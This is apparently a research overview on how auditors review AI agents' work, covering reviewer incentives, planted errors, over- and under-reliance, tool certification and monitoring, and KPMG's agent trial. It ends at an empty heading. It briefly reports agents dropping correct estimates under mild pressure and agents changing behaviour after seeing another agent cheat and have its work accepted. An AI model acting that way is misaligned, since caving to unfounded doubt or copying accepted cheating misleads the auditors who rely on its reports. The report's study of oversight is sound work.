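A reviewer who approves everything unread still earns W whenever the agent was right. Checking earns an extra W only if the agent was wrong and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability p × d. Checking is therefore worthwhile for the reviewer only if:

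p × d × W ≥ k, so W ≥ k / (p × d)

Because p is in the denominator, halving the agent's error rate doubles the pay needed. Suppose that a check costs the reviewer £5 of effort and finds 75% of errors, and that an uncaught error costs the firm £4,000. These are the average costs per item:

| Agent's error rate | Pay needed per correct item | Firm's cost with review (pay plus missed errors) | Firm's cost without review |
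|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £67 | £165 | £400 |
| 5% | £133 | £182 | £200 |
| 1% | £667 | £675 | £40 |

When the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the firm's lowest cost rises from £165 to £182, so it would have been better off with the less accurate agent. At 1%, the firm's cheapest choice is to have no review, even though a proper check would prevent £30 of expected losses for £5 of effort.

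The pay is so high because nearly all of it rewards the reviewer for the agent's accuracy. If the agent gets 1% of items wrong, a reviewer who never opens a contract still collects £667 on 99 of every 100 items.

Spot checks don't solve this, because a firm that verifies one item in ten and pays only for those has to make each payment ten times as large. Yin and colleagues prove that the problem affects every payment rule based only on whether the final outputs are right. Under a simple rule like the one above, pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. For more elaborate rules and a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, the minimum they prove grows with the logarithm of 1/p, which is much slower but still has no upper limit.

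Auditors aren't paid a fee for each correct contract. They care about their reputation and their licence, and many take pride in careful work. The Wharton article says that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but the model assumes a self-interested reviewer, so it can't establish that. Fear of dismissal could also motivate reviewers as much as a very large payment, but that depends on somebody discovering the missed error. If only one missed error in ten is discovered, the penalty has to be ten times as severe to have the same effect, and a misread contract in an old audit file may never be discovered.

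The model is most convincing when applied to junior staff who confirm thousands of extracted values. A partner has more to lose from a single bad opinion but sees far fewer individual items.

### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the firm deliberately make a small share of the agent's outputs wrong and pay the reviewer a bonus for correcting one of them. The bonus has to be at least k / (s × d), where s is the share of planted errors. It no longer depends on the agent's own error rate.

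With planted errors in 5% of items, the bonus in the example is £133. The reviewer earns it on only 3.75% of items, so it costs the firm an average of £5 per item, the same as the cost of the effort. At an error rate of 1%, the firm's total cost falls to £15 per item plus the cost of preparing the planted errors, compared with £40 with no review.

Planting errors works only if reviewers can't tell them from real ones. A firm can create errors by altering correct outputs, but these may look artificial, like the stray decimals that gave away some of the errors in *FinVerBench*. It can instead reuse mistakes that its agents made and people corrected. These are more realistic, but the firm needs a large enough stock of them.

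Yin and colleagues designed their planted-error scheme for tasks such as data labelling, where a stray error does limited harm. In an audit, a planted error left in place could become part of the evidence for the auditor's opinion. The firm would have to keep a list of the planted errors and restore every correct value before anyone relied on the work. It should also count false alarms, since reviewers paid bonuses for finding errors may start flagging correct items.

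Planted errors also let the firm give feedback at once, because it already knows the right answer. In the third puzzle experiment, feedback and pay together doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected. Shaw and Nave didn't test the two separately, so the effect of feedback alone is unclear. Their participants were online volunteers solving puzzles, and auditors might respond differently.

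### Making someone answer for the result

Less Clicks also reports that the team behind the 1999 study found in 2000 that accountability reduced automation bias. Wiles recommends giving every agent a human owner who answers for its mistakes. That recommendation fits the finding that managers felt less responsible and found fewer errors in the same situation, though Wiles and colleagues didn't test whether naming an owner would help.

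The engagement partner is formally responsible for everything in the audit file, but that responsibility may be too remote to affect the person looking at a particular contract. A firm could record who compared the delivery date with the delivery note and have that person explain the conclusion to the manager.

Reviewers who are held accountable also need the means to do the job. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer is present but can't exercise independent judgment. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection they need. An associate who has to approve 200 contracts by the evening would fail that test for lack of time, even if the firm holds them accountable.

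### Judging first and opening the source

To avoid anchoring, reviewers can form their own view before they see the agent's. *Human in the Loop or Rubber Stamp?*, an article by the consultancy Innovation Vista, says Buçinca and colleagues showed that this works better than every attempt to tell people to be vigilant. One group's research could not establish that about every attempt, but the idea fits the other evidence. In the puzzle experiments, people who used the chatbot once or never did about equally well whether its answers were right or wrong. But they had chosen to work that way, so they may have been more independent to begin with.

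An audit system could ask the auditor for the delivery date before showing the agent's answer, as a firm could also do with an AI reviewer. But the auditor would then be redoing the agent's work, which removes much of the time saved. With 3,000 contracts, this makes sense only for the largest or riskiest ones and a random sample of the rest. For a single important estimate, such as the warranty reserve, the extra work would be small compared with the harm an error could do.

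Sending reviewers to the source instead of the summary is meant to make errors easier to detect. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the effectiveness of oversight depends partly on how detectable the errors are. Being more diligent doesn't help a reviewer detect an error that the material on the screen doesn't reveal. The people in *Looks Fine to Me* had this problem. They did plenty of checking but didn't produce the evidence they needed.

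A firm can therefore name the document that would prove the agent wrong and require the reviewer to open it. For the manufacturer's £900,000 contract, that document is the delivery note.

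## How far auditors rely on AI output

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output. An auditor who opens the delivery note and finds that the agent was right should accept the agent's work. Rejecting correct work also does harm, especially when an agent has found a real misstatement and the auditor dismisses it.

Suppose an auditor reviews 100 of the agent's outputs in the manufacturer's audit, with these invented results:

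| | Agent was right | Agent was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor accepts | 81 | 6 |
| Auditor rejects | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 90 | 10 |

The auditor accepted six wrong outputs and rejected nine correct ones. The overall level of trust still looks about right, because the auditor accepted 87 outputs and the agent got 90 right. Training that encourages more trust might lead the auditor to accept some of the nine correct outputs, but it would probably also let through more wrong ones. Training that encourages more doubt would do the opposite.

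The harm from rejecting a correct AI output depends on what the auditor does next. If the auditor doubts a delivery date given by the AI but confirms it against the delivery note, the firm loses a few minutes. If the auditor dismisses a correct finding that the warranty reserve is £2 million too low and accepts management's figure, the misstatement stays in the accounts.

### Auditors who discounted evidence from AI

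*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) was the first experiment to find this kind of under-reliance among auditors, and it predates today's agents. Auditors proposed smaller corrections to a client's estimate when the evidence against it came from their firm's AI system instead of a human specialist.

The working paper behind it, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment. The participants were 170 senior associates at Big Four firms with about four years' experience. They audited a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount it sets aside for loans that customers may not repay. Their own firm's evidence suggested that the allowance was too low and that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. All participants saw the same evidence, but some read that it came from the firm's valuation specialists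 and others that it came from an AI system called Amadeus.

The experiment also varied how the bank had valued the property behind the loans. In one version, bank staff used their own judgment. In the other, the bank applied market price indices to every loan in the same way. That looked more rigorous, but management had used only the two most favourable of three available indices. These are the average corrections the auditors proposed:

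| Source of the audit firm's evidence | Bank used market indices | Bank used staff judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $19.8 million | $22.1 million |
| AI system | $11.2 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank's method looked rigorous, auditors proposed 71% of the $28 million adjustment if the evidence came from people and 40% if it came from AI. The source of the evidence made little difference when the method clearly relied on judgment.

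The analysis behind the table left out 29 people who had misremembered the source of the evidence or the bank's method. When they are included, the difference between the two columns could be due to chance.

Auditors didn't fully adopt the human specialists' evidence either. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) notes that PCAOB inspections have repeatedly found deficiencies in how auditors use specialists. So even if auditors relied on AI as much as they rely on people, there would still be a problem.

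### Advice that makes auditors feel inadequate

Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) argue in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (*Contemporary Accounting Research*) that experienced auditors discount AI advice partly to protect their self-esteem. Firms now praise digital skills, which many experienced auditors consider their weakest.

*Study*, a University of Illinois news article (Moone, 2026), describes two experiments with highly experienced auditors from the Netherlands. The researchers recruited them through several major audit firms and collected their answers in person, on paper, to avoid distractions.

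Participants first ranked their professional skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about their strongest skills and others about their weakest, supposedly as a separate task.

Next, the auditors assessed a discount rate a client's management had proposed for a valuation. A discount rate converts future cash into today's value, and a small change can make a large difference: £1 million due in ten years is worth about £463,000 today at 8%, but only £386,000 at 10%. Management's rate was aggressive, and a valuation specialist told the auditors so. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion stayed the same, and the only difference was whether the specialist had relied on AI to a greater or lesser extent.

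Auditors who had written about their weakest skills discounted a specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI. They also considered the specialist less competent and accepted more of management's aggressive estimate. Auditors who had written about their strengths did not react this way.

Every participant in the first experiment wrote about either their strengths or their weaknesses, so the results couldn't show whether writing about strengths had increased reliance on AI-based advice or writing about weaknesses had reduced it. The second experiment added a neutral group, who described their commute. Auditors who wrote about their strengths gave the advice more weight than this group did, so the exercise, which psychologists call self-affirmation, did increase reliance.

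The exercise is easy to use, but the specialist in these experiments was always right, so giving the advice more weight always improved the audit. The exercise might also make auditors more willing to accept bad advice. A firm that wants to use it should first test it on a mix of right and wrong advice. It should also check how long the effect lasts, since participants did the exercise immediately before the case.

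### The weaker evidence that auditors rely too much

*Automation bias and the "Goldilocks Effect" in auditing blockchain* (Campbell, Ramamoorti and Calderon, 2023) is the audit study that most directly claims to find over-reliance. It surveyed members of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the main US accounting body, about audit evidence from blockchains, which are shared digital records whose entries are hard to alter.

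The study distinguished three attitudes. Auditors with a "halo" view trust the technology too much and do too little work, while those with a "hype" view trust it too little and do too much. "Goldilocks" auditors have about the right level of trust and do about the right amount of work. The answers leaned mostly towards the halo view, regardless of which of management's assertions the question was about.

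That kind of trust would be a mistake in the manufacturer's audit. If the company entered the £900,000 sale on a blockchain in December, the record would be hard to tamper with, but the machine would still have arrived in January. The survey is only indirect evidence about AI agents, because it recorded how respondents evaluated evidence from a different technology and didn't test whether they would catch an agent's mistake.

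Research on generative AI in auditing warns about over-reliance more often than it measures it. Noma (2025), in *Study on the Potential Utilization of Generative AI in Audit Practices*, a paper from Japan's financial regulator, lists over-reliance among the concerns. Seethamraju and Hecimovic's qualitative study of audit firms examined automation bias, complacency, loss of skills and an "illusion of competence". It found firms prepared to manage these risks by controlling where staff use AI tools and by training early-career auditors. That finding doesn't show how often auditors accept wrong output.

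No published experiment appears to have measured how often practising auditors approve a faulty workpaper from a generative AI system. The best evidence comes from other fields, where managers and teachers let many errors through. The imbalance in the findings may reflect what researchers have tested more than how auditors behave. In the experiments on bank loans and discount rates, the AI-based advice was sound, so auditors could err only by trusting it too little.

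### Why the same auditor can make both mistakes

In both of those experiments, the advice contradicted the client. Auditors who believed it faced an argument with management and probably more work, which they could avoid by doubting the advice and accepting management's figure.

When an agent's finished workpaper lists no exceptions, accepting it is easier than opening the contract to check. Auditors who take the easier option will defer to AI when its output supports the client's numbers and discount it when its output conflicts with them, so they approve the numbers in both cases.

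This explanation fits the loan experiment, where auditors discounted AI most when management's method looked easy to defend. It is probably incomplete, because writing about their own strengths made auditors more receptive to AI-based advice, even though it made disagreeing with management no easier. A direct test would give the same auditors some AI outputs that agree with the client and some that contradict it, and include errors in both kinds.

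The two mistakes can also add up. Suppose the agent correctly reports that the warranty reserve is £2 million too low, but wrongly reports that the £900,000 sale belongs in December. An auditor who rejects the finding on the reserve and accepts the one on the sale leaves two errors in the accounts, both of which overstate profit. A firm that tracked only how often its auditors overruled the agent might see this as healthy scepticism.

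Wrong output that agrees with the client is probably the most dangerous kind. If the agent wrongly flags a sale as booked too early, management will object and can produce the delivery note, but management has little reason to complain if the agent wrongly clears the sale. A firm that tests its reviewers with planted errors should include false "no exceptions" conclusions, along with correct findings against the client to see whether auditors dismiss them.

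### How clients respond to an AI-based figure

Clients also react to where a figure came from, which affects the negotiation over corrections. Emily Griffith, Cassandra Estep and Nikki MacKenzie studied this in *How Do Financial Executives Respond to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

*Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2026) describes an experiment with 115 financial executives, 62% of whom were chief executives, CFOs or controllers. Each had to set a value for a fictional company's patent after seeing the auditor's estimate. The executives read that their own company used either human valuation specialists or AI for its financial reporting, and that the auditor's estimate came from either a person or an AI system. The researchers measured how far each executive moved the company's valuation of the patent towards the auditor's.

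Executives whose company supposedly used AI moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure, a difference of $1,045,391, when the figure came from AI rather than a person. Executives at companies without AI rated the two sources as about equally reasonable.

In the experiment, executives preferred AI evidence only when their own company also used AI, so the Wisconsin School of Business's conclusion that financial managers trust AI is broader than the result. The experiment also measured movement towards the auditor's number, which improves the accounts only if that number is right.

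When an auditor's correction is sound, a receptive client may let the auditor get the error fixed more easily. But a client's objections can also expose an auditor's mistake. If executives defer to an AI-based estimate, they may be less likely to challenge a wrong one, so the audit team shouldn't treat the client's agreement as evidence that the agent was right.

### What auditors say they trust

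Surveys give a mixed picture of auditors' attitudes to AI, and two recent ones come from companies that sell audit software. *Trust in AI Fell* (Peters, 2026) reports a survey by DataSnipper, the software company Peters runs. The share of audit and finance professionals who trusted AI to deliver quality at scale fell from 78% to 55% in a year. About 80% were comfortable with AI extracting data, comparing documents and doing a first pass, but only 38% were comfortable with AI giving the final sign-off.

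Partners who review AI-assisted work trusted it more (79%) than the staff who produce it (50%). Peters argues that people closer to the work have seen where AI fails. That may be right, but partners also see the work after staff have corrected it, so the AI could look more reliable to them. If so, a partner might trust the agent because of an associate's corrections, and then see less need for the associate's check.

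Peters also states that trust fell most among the heaviest users. The figures for partners and staff don't establish this, because they compare the two groups at one point in time and don't show whose trust changed.

The other vendor, Caseware, found that 66% of auditors used AI for some functions and 53% thought it could improve audit quality. According to Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust*, 88% agreed "to at least some degree" that AI could undermine professional judgment, so the figure includes both mild and serious concern.

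These survey answers are opinions about AI and don't measure how much auditors rely on it. An auditor who calls AI risky in a survey can still get tired and approve an agent's workpaper without checking it carefully.

### Can juniors review work they have never done?

Agents are taking over the routine work through which juniors used to learn the job, and ICAEW's *Are businesses expecting too much of AI?* (2026) describes growing pressure on firms to cut junior roles.

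Carl Mayes of the AICPA argues that people can't recognise good work if they have never done it themselves. In *How accountants learn judgment in the age of AI* (Runyon, 2026), an article published by the software and information company Thomson Reuters, he proposes that juniors get this experience through simulation, completing many practice audits or tax returns before supervising an AI's version. One firm already does this for tax returns, using an internal tool built like a game.

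Simulation has an advantage over the old apprenticeship, because the firm can plant errors and tell juniors at once which they missed. In a real audit, juniors may reconcile accounts for weeks without coming across a serious error, and any errors they miss may never be found. But a practice case can't easily reproduce a client who delays, answers only in part or becomes defensive when asked for a document.

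Firms also disagree with the bleakest view of the change. EY described it to Alkan as a move "from repetitive execution toward judgment-led oversight". If juniors spend less time copying figures, they could spend more on unusual contracts and learn judgment sooner. That will happen only if the firm gives them the time and they have enough technical knowledge to use it.

The AICPA's own findings raise doubts about the second condition. According to Runyon, tax firms report that more than half of new staff need extra teaching in basics such as debits and credits. Yet one large firm that Mayes cites as innovative has halved its technical training to make room for exercises in critical thinking. Even a sceptical associate will struggle to challenge an agent's answer without knowing when to record revenue.

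Relying on AI could reduce auditors' motivation as well as their knowledge. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, a research proposal with no results, Holmstrom and Peters predict that auditors who hand a task to generative AI will feel less in control, less competent and less connected to colleagues. They expect this to worsen auditors' judgment even on later tasks done without AI. To test this, they propose having some auditors complete a loan-loss task themselves while others prompt an AI to do it.

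Working with AI may also help junior auditors raise problems that they would otherwise hesitate to bother a manager with. In an experiment in *You've Got a Chatbot Friend in Me*, auditors were more likely to speak up about an audit issue when they used a generative AI chatbot, especially if they worked remotely.

Experience doesn't guarantee good review. The experienced auditors in the Dutch study dismissed sound advice, and the managers who reviewed budgets and job descriptions missed more than half of the errors. It is harder to say whether reviewers need hands-on experience. Researchers could test this by training one group by having them do the work and another by having them review an agent's version, then giving both groups the same faulty workpapers. Firms may not notice a loss of skill for several years, because today's managers learned the work before agents took it over.

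### Do explanations help or only persuade?

Reviewers need some account of an agent's reasoning to spot a wrong assumption, but the reasons an agent gives can also make a wrong conclusion more convincing. Liu and Gao summarise research outside auditing in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance on AI, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone.

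A firm should judge an explanation by whether it makes an error easier to find. In the manufacturer's audit, a reviewer can check "control passed on 4 January, according to the signed delivery note on page 3" in seconds. "The warranty rate appears reasonable in light of industry conditions and management's experience" may sound just as professional, but it gives the reviewer almost nothing to check.

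Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose that accountants record their own estimate before seeing the AI's output. They then see the output with links to its sources, check the evidence and reasoning, and write a conclusion that explains which advice to accept or reject.

The researchers also raise objections to their own proposal. An accountant whose first estimate is wrong may become attached to it and reject good advice. Compulsory checks can become a formality, and they take time that the team may need elsewhere. So far, the researchers have had two people classify 20 made-up cases, and the two mostly agreed. The researchers haven't tested whether the procedure improves anyone's judgment.

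Links to sources have limits too. In another test, Huang, Xiao and Wang used a search program to find the pages behind 18 figures in three banks' annual reports. The right page ranked first for 13 figures and in the top three for all 18. Someone still had to find the right cell on the page and confirm the figure's period and unit.

### Do older findings apply to agents?

Only 4% of the senior associates in the loan experiment had worked with AI on an audit. Auditors who use it every week may have lost some of that initial distrust, or they may have seen enough failures to distrust it more. The AI in the experiment only supplied evidence for one estimate, whereas an agent can also answer questions, redo its work and take instructions.

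Benjamin Commerford and Jenny Ulla found that auditors relied more on an algorithm that learns from new information than on a fixed one, mainly when the estimate was very uncertain. Gies Business' *Study* (2025), a university news article, describes the two experiments, in which experienced auditors and people with business degrees valued a patent. An agent that changes its plan as new documents arrive may seem to learn in the same way, even if its underlying model stays the same, so auditors may rely on it more. The experiments did not show that the learning algorithm deserved the extra trust.

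Giving auditors some input into the AI's work can also change how much they rely on it. According to Huang, Xiao and Wang, a 2024 experiment by Commerford and colleagues found that the effect depends on how far people believe that outside forces control what happens to them. Agents accept far more input than older tools, so auditors may differ even more in how they respond.

Some of the old findings are also likely to last because, whatever the technology, an auditor can want to avoid an argument with the client or feel that a new tool devalues years of experience. The Dutch study supports this, but it is older than its 2026 publication date suggests. Holmstrom and Peters cite a version from 2023, before the large firms put agents into their audit platforms.

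The direction of these effects may therefore carry over, but their size probably won't. A firm can't assume that its auditors will discount an agent's findings as much as the seniors in the loan experiment did, or at all.

Some agents in Wang's experiment gave up a correct estimate under mild pressure. The older experiments couldn't detect this problem because the AI's evidence stayed the same however much the auditor doubted it. If an auditor's unfounded doubt makes an agent give up a correct estimate, the final workpaper will show the auditor and the agent in agreement.

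## How firms test and monitor audit tools, and what is known from practice

An auditor who corrects a delivery date that an agent misread usually can't tell whether the mistake was a one-off or a fault that also affects the firm's other audits. The firm can find out by testing the agent on cases with known answers and comparing results across teams. An associate who misunderstands a delivery term will get it wrong on a handful of audits, but an agent may repeat the same error on every audit where a team uses it.

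### Certifying a tool for one use

Under the FRC's 2026 guidance, a firm certifies a tool for a stated use, not for audit work in general. An agent that reads machinery contracts well may read leases badly. The firm decides how broadly to define each use. A broad definition, such as "all sales contracts", means fewer certifications but more testing for each.

Certification can cover the information that goes into the tool, the tool's design and the quality of its output. Firms usually buy the language model from a developer that may not disclose the model's training data or inner workings. The FRC doesn't rule out such models, but a firm that can't examine them has to rely more on testing their output.

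The FRC lists four kinds of test case. The examples here are hypothetical:

| Kind of case | In the manufacturer's audit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | One machine, with a contract, delivery note and invoice that agree |
| Edge | A machine that arrives in two parts, one on each side of the year-end |
| Diverse | Contracts from other industries, with different layouts and terms |
| Known weakness | A missing delivery note, to see whether the agent invents a date |

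Firms can also test the agent on ambiguous contracts that it should escalate. An agent that escalated everything would pass this test, so firms should also count how often the agent escalates clear contracts.

In the FRC's contract-review example, the firm tests each prompt separately and then the whole tool. It also checks whether realistic combinations of warning signs produce a high enough risk score. Suppose a refund clause scores 4, an unusually long term 3 and a bonus 2, and auditors test contracts that score above 10. A contract with all three warning signs would score only 9, so auditors would not test it, even if the model had read every clause correctly.

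Summaries are harder to mark because there is no single right answer. The FRC suggests structured criteria to reduce bias and inconsistency. To test summaries of board minutes, a firm could list the ten matters that a good summary must include and count how many appear.

The hypothetical firm in the board-minutes example also improves its prompts when early tests reveal problems. That is sensible, but the firm then needs new test cases to measure the final version, because a prompt rewritten to catch the lawsuit in one set of minutes will catch it when the firm repeats the test.

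Before full certification, a firm can release a tool to a few teams. According to the FRC, these teams often also carry out the alternative procedures in full. This takes more work than using the tool alone, but it lets the firm see how the tool performs on real clients' files while the audit still relies on the older method.

### When good test results allow lighter review

The FRC accepts that a firm may need less human review if a tool consistently does well in testing and staff know how to use it. It may need more if auditors write their own prompts, because the firm can't test those prompts in advance.

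This seems reasonable, since an hour spent confirming a reliable tool's output is an hour not spent on the warranty reserve. But it depends on the tests resembling the live work. Suppose an agent reads 98% of standard contracts correctly, but only 80% of contracts that the parties later amended. The firm tests it mostly on standard contracts, while most of the manufacturer's contracts have amendments:

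| | Test set | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contracts with amendments | 10% | 60% |
| Agent's overall accuracy | 96.2% | 87.2% |
| Errors in 3,000 contracts | 114 | 384 |
| Errors left after a light review that finds 40% | 68 | 230 |
| Errors left after a full review that finds 75% | 29 | 96 |

A firm that chose the light review because of the test results would expect about 68 errors to remain but would get about 230, even though the agent is no worse at either type of contract than it was in the tests. If the firm recorded accuracy separately for each type, the audit team could work out what to expect from its own client.

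Test files can also be tidier than real ones, with clean text instead of poor scans and no missing documents. A firm that tests an agent alone may not learn how it behaves after seeing another agent cheat and have its work accepted, or when a partner challenges a correct answer. Both situations changed some agents' behaviour in the experiments by Vaid and Wang.

Lighter review also makes such problems harder to discover. Reviewers would probably notice that the agent handled amendments poorly if they read every contract, but might miss it if they looked at only a few. A firm that reduces review should therefore have someone check a random sample thoroughly against the source documents.

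### Recertifying after a change

The FRC gives several reasons to recertify a tool: an update that materially alters its performance, a materially different use, problems in practice, changes to standards or firm policies, or the passage of time.

A firm often can't tell whether an update matters until it has tested the new version. The developer may also update the model on its own schedule, so the FRC advises firms to monitor updates and control whether and how they reach the audit tool. A newer model can do worse than an older one, as happened in *FinVerBench*.

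A firm can keep a fixed set of test cases and run each new version of a tool on it before release. It should compare the individual answers as well as the totals. Suppose the old version gets 480 of 500 cases right and the new one gets 485, correcting 17 old mistakes but making 12 new ones. If all 12 involve machines that the manufacturer has sold but is still storing for the customer, the update has made the tool worse for any client with many such sales.

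A change in auditors' work can matter as much as a change in the software. If the firm in the board-minutes example stopped requiring auditors to read the minutes, it would need to retest the tool to a higher standard, even if the tool hadn't changed.

### Monitoring tools in live audits

Monitoring should reveal problems that the tests missed. The FRC suggests tracking the quality and consistency of a tool's output, patterns of failure, unexpected behaviour and the effect on audit quality.

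The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the largest UK audit firms certify automated tools and techniques, a category that includes AI. It covered Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC, BDO and Forvis Mazars, and found "no formal monitoring performed by the firms to quantify the audit quality impact" (Accountancy Age, *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality*, 2025). The firms mainly tracked how much staff used the tools (Scottish Financial News, *FRC*), and some lacked performance indicators for them (caalley, *Big accounting firms fail to track AI impact on audit quality*, 2025).

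At the time of the review, the firms were already using the tools widely but had no formal measure of their effect on audit quality. Usage figures don't measure this, because a widely used tool can still produce wrong results. The review doesn't show that the tools made audits worse, and the firms may have improved their monitoring since then.

Other measures are more useful but can also mislead:

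| What the firm tracks | What a reassuring number could hide |
|---|---|
| Corrections by auditors | Reviewers have stopped looking carefully |
| Cases the agent escalates | The agent is confident when it is wrong |
| Complaints from audit teams | Teams haven't noticed the errors |
| Errors in a random sample, checked against the sources | The people checking the sample miss errors too |

If auditors' corrections fall from 30 to 10 per 1,000 outputs, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have become careless. Checking a random sample of outputs can help distinguish the two. If the error rate in the sample also falls by about two-thirds, the agent has probably improved. If it stays the same, the reviewers are probably missing more errors.

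### What the rules require

The main international rule is ISQM 1, the quality-management standard for audit firms. It requires a firm to set quality objectives, identify what could prevent it from meeting them, respond to those risks and monitor whether the responses work. According to the FRC's summary of the UK version, the firm's system must provide reasonable assurance that its staff follow professional standards. The system must cover the firm's resources, including technology. Firms often certify tools to meet these duties, but the standard doesn't set a maximum error rate for an AI agent.

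The PCAOB's new standard for audits under its rules, QC 1000, is due to take effect on 15 December 2026. The SEC approved the final amendments on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*), which left that date unchanged (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*).

The PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control* requires firms to have policies to ensure that technology has the capacity, integrity, resilience, availability, reliability and security that audits need. The PCAOB staff's nonbinding *QC 1000 Questions and Answers* (2026) suggests that integrity and reliability may matter most for AI tools, because auditors use their output to make decisions.

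The staff also say that firms can use one set of policies for several tools that share functions or characteristics, such as the use of AI. This saves paperwork, but a firm shouldn't combine the tools' test results, because an average for "AI tools" would hide the difference between how they perform on easy work, such as journal entries, and on hard work, such as revenue.

According to another staff answer, limited evidence, such as a single test, may be enough to document that an automated safeguard in a firm's own quality system operates, if the IT controls around it work throughout the period. This makes sense for fixed code that compares staff investments with a list of audit clients. A single test would be weak evidence for an AI reviewer, because its answers can vary from one run to the next.

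QC 1000 also requires firms to monitor completed audits, including at least one for each engagement partner per cycle, and to justify any cycle longer than three years. Inspecting completed audits may catch a tool's errors, but a faulty update can affect hundreds of audits before an inspector reviews one, so firms also need to monitor the tools directly.

The amendments removed one possible outside check by dropping the original standard's requirement that firms auditing more than 100 listed companies have someone independent evaluate the main judgments in their assessments of their own quality systems, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*. The PCAOB expects the changes to reduce the burden on firms without weakening investor protection. It also shortened how long firms must keep quality-control records from seven years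 to five.

In the United States, the AICPA issued a practice aid in October 2026. AICPA practice aids are non-authoritative and don't change the auditing standards, so a firm that follows one must still meet those standards.

### Who answers for a missed error

The engagement partner is responsible for the audit, including any mistakes made by an associate or an agent, and the firm is responsible for the system that supplied and approved the agent. A software supplier may owe the firm compensation under their contract, but it doesn't become responsible for the audit opinion. Mark Babington of the FRC told the *Financial Times* that auditors remain accountable for explaining and verifying machine output, according to Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*.

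An auditor who misses a misstatement has broken the rules only if the team or the firm failed to do the work that the standards require.

Suppose the agent misreads the delivery date on the £900,000 contract, and an associate signs off without opening the delivery note. If the firm's method required the associate to open it, the failure is mainly in how the team did and supervised the work. If the method didn't, and the firm had tested the agent only on much simpler contracts, the failure is mainly in certification. The partner is responsible for the audit in both cases, but retraining the associate would fix only the first problem.

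Under QC 1000, a firm that finds a deficiency in an audit has to consider whether its quality system is also deficient. If an agent made the error, that should include checking whether other teams used the same version of the agent on similar contracts.

Partners may know little about how the firm tested a tool. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) requires documentation of AI tools on the audit file, but lets firms keep some information about development and operation centrally. This avoids copying the same test results into thousands of files, but a partner could then approve an agent's work without knowing, for example, that the tests included hardly any amended contracts. It would help to include a short statement on the file of what the tests covered and where the tool did badly.

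Under QC 1000, firms are also expected to understand how outside suppliers develop and maintain the tools they provide. That may be difficult when a supplier keeps its training data secret, but a firm can at least insist on advance notice of updates and access to the supplier's test results.

### KPMG's trial on a real company

KPMG in the UK ran the most ambitious public trial so far, *Project Exponential*, in 2026. More than 100 agents worked through every phase of an audit of an unnamed mid-sized company in London's FTSE 250 index. KPMG carried out its normal audit at the same time and did not use the agents' work to sign off the accounts.

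*KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026) reports that two partners, a director, senior managers and junior accountants built the system in four months and ran it. The agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed next steps and drafted findings. People set the objectives, supplied information about the company and earlier audits, and reviewed the work. *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* (Kobie, 2026) reports that they also checked the work throughout and signed off the trial's results.

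Cath Burnet, head of KPMG's UK audit practice, said the agents went deeper than the human team in several areas and sometimes asked better questions. At least once, an auditor had to step in because an agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents. The system recorded every interaction with a timestamp, which should help KPMG trace such failures.

Burnet says that the AI-based audit was "aligning" with the normal one "in most cases" (Ingham, 2026, *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans*). That is encouraging, but KPMG doesn't appear to have published how many errors the agents made, how many the people caught or how often the two audits disagreed.

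Agreement can be high even when the agents find no problems. Suppose the normal audit reaches 100 conclusions, 5 of which identify a problem. Agents that reported no problems would agree with 95 of those conclusions while missing all 5 problems. The two audits could also agree because both made the same mistake. The information from earlier audits may have made agreement more likely, especially if it included the previous team's conclusions.

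Counts of the misstatements each side found would be much more informative. Suppose the human team found 20 genuine misstatements, the agents found 18, and 15 of these were the same. If the two searches were independent, an estimate of the total is:

total = (team's findings × agents' findings) / findings in common = (20 × 18) / 15 = 24

The agents' detection rate would then be 18 out of 24, or 75%, and the human team's would be 20 out of 24, or 83%. Together they found 23 different misstatements, so both would have missed about one. If some misstatements are hard for both people and agents to find, the true total is higher and both detection rates are lower. The estimate also needs a separate team to decide which findings are genuine, preferably without knowing whether the agents or the human team made them.

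Burnet also pointed out that agents can test all of a company's data where people would take a sample. She compared sampling to dipping a fishing net into a river, and AI testing to putting a net across it. Reading all 3,000 of the manufacturer's contracts would remove the risk of choosing the wrong 60. But if 100 contracts contained errors and the agent detected 75% of them, it would still miss 25. It also couldn't find a sale that left no trace in the company's records.

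KPMG plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits. This should provide better evidence, although Burnet warned that few companies have data clean enough for large-scale use of agents. If KPMG chooses companies with unusually clean data, the results may not apply to its other clients. PwC has also run end-to-end AI audits alongside normal ones, according to Daily Pioneer.

### Failures that became public

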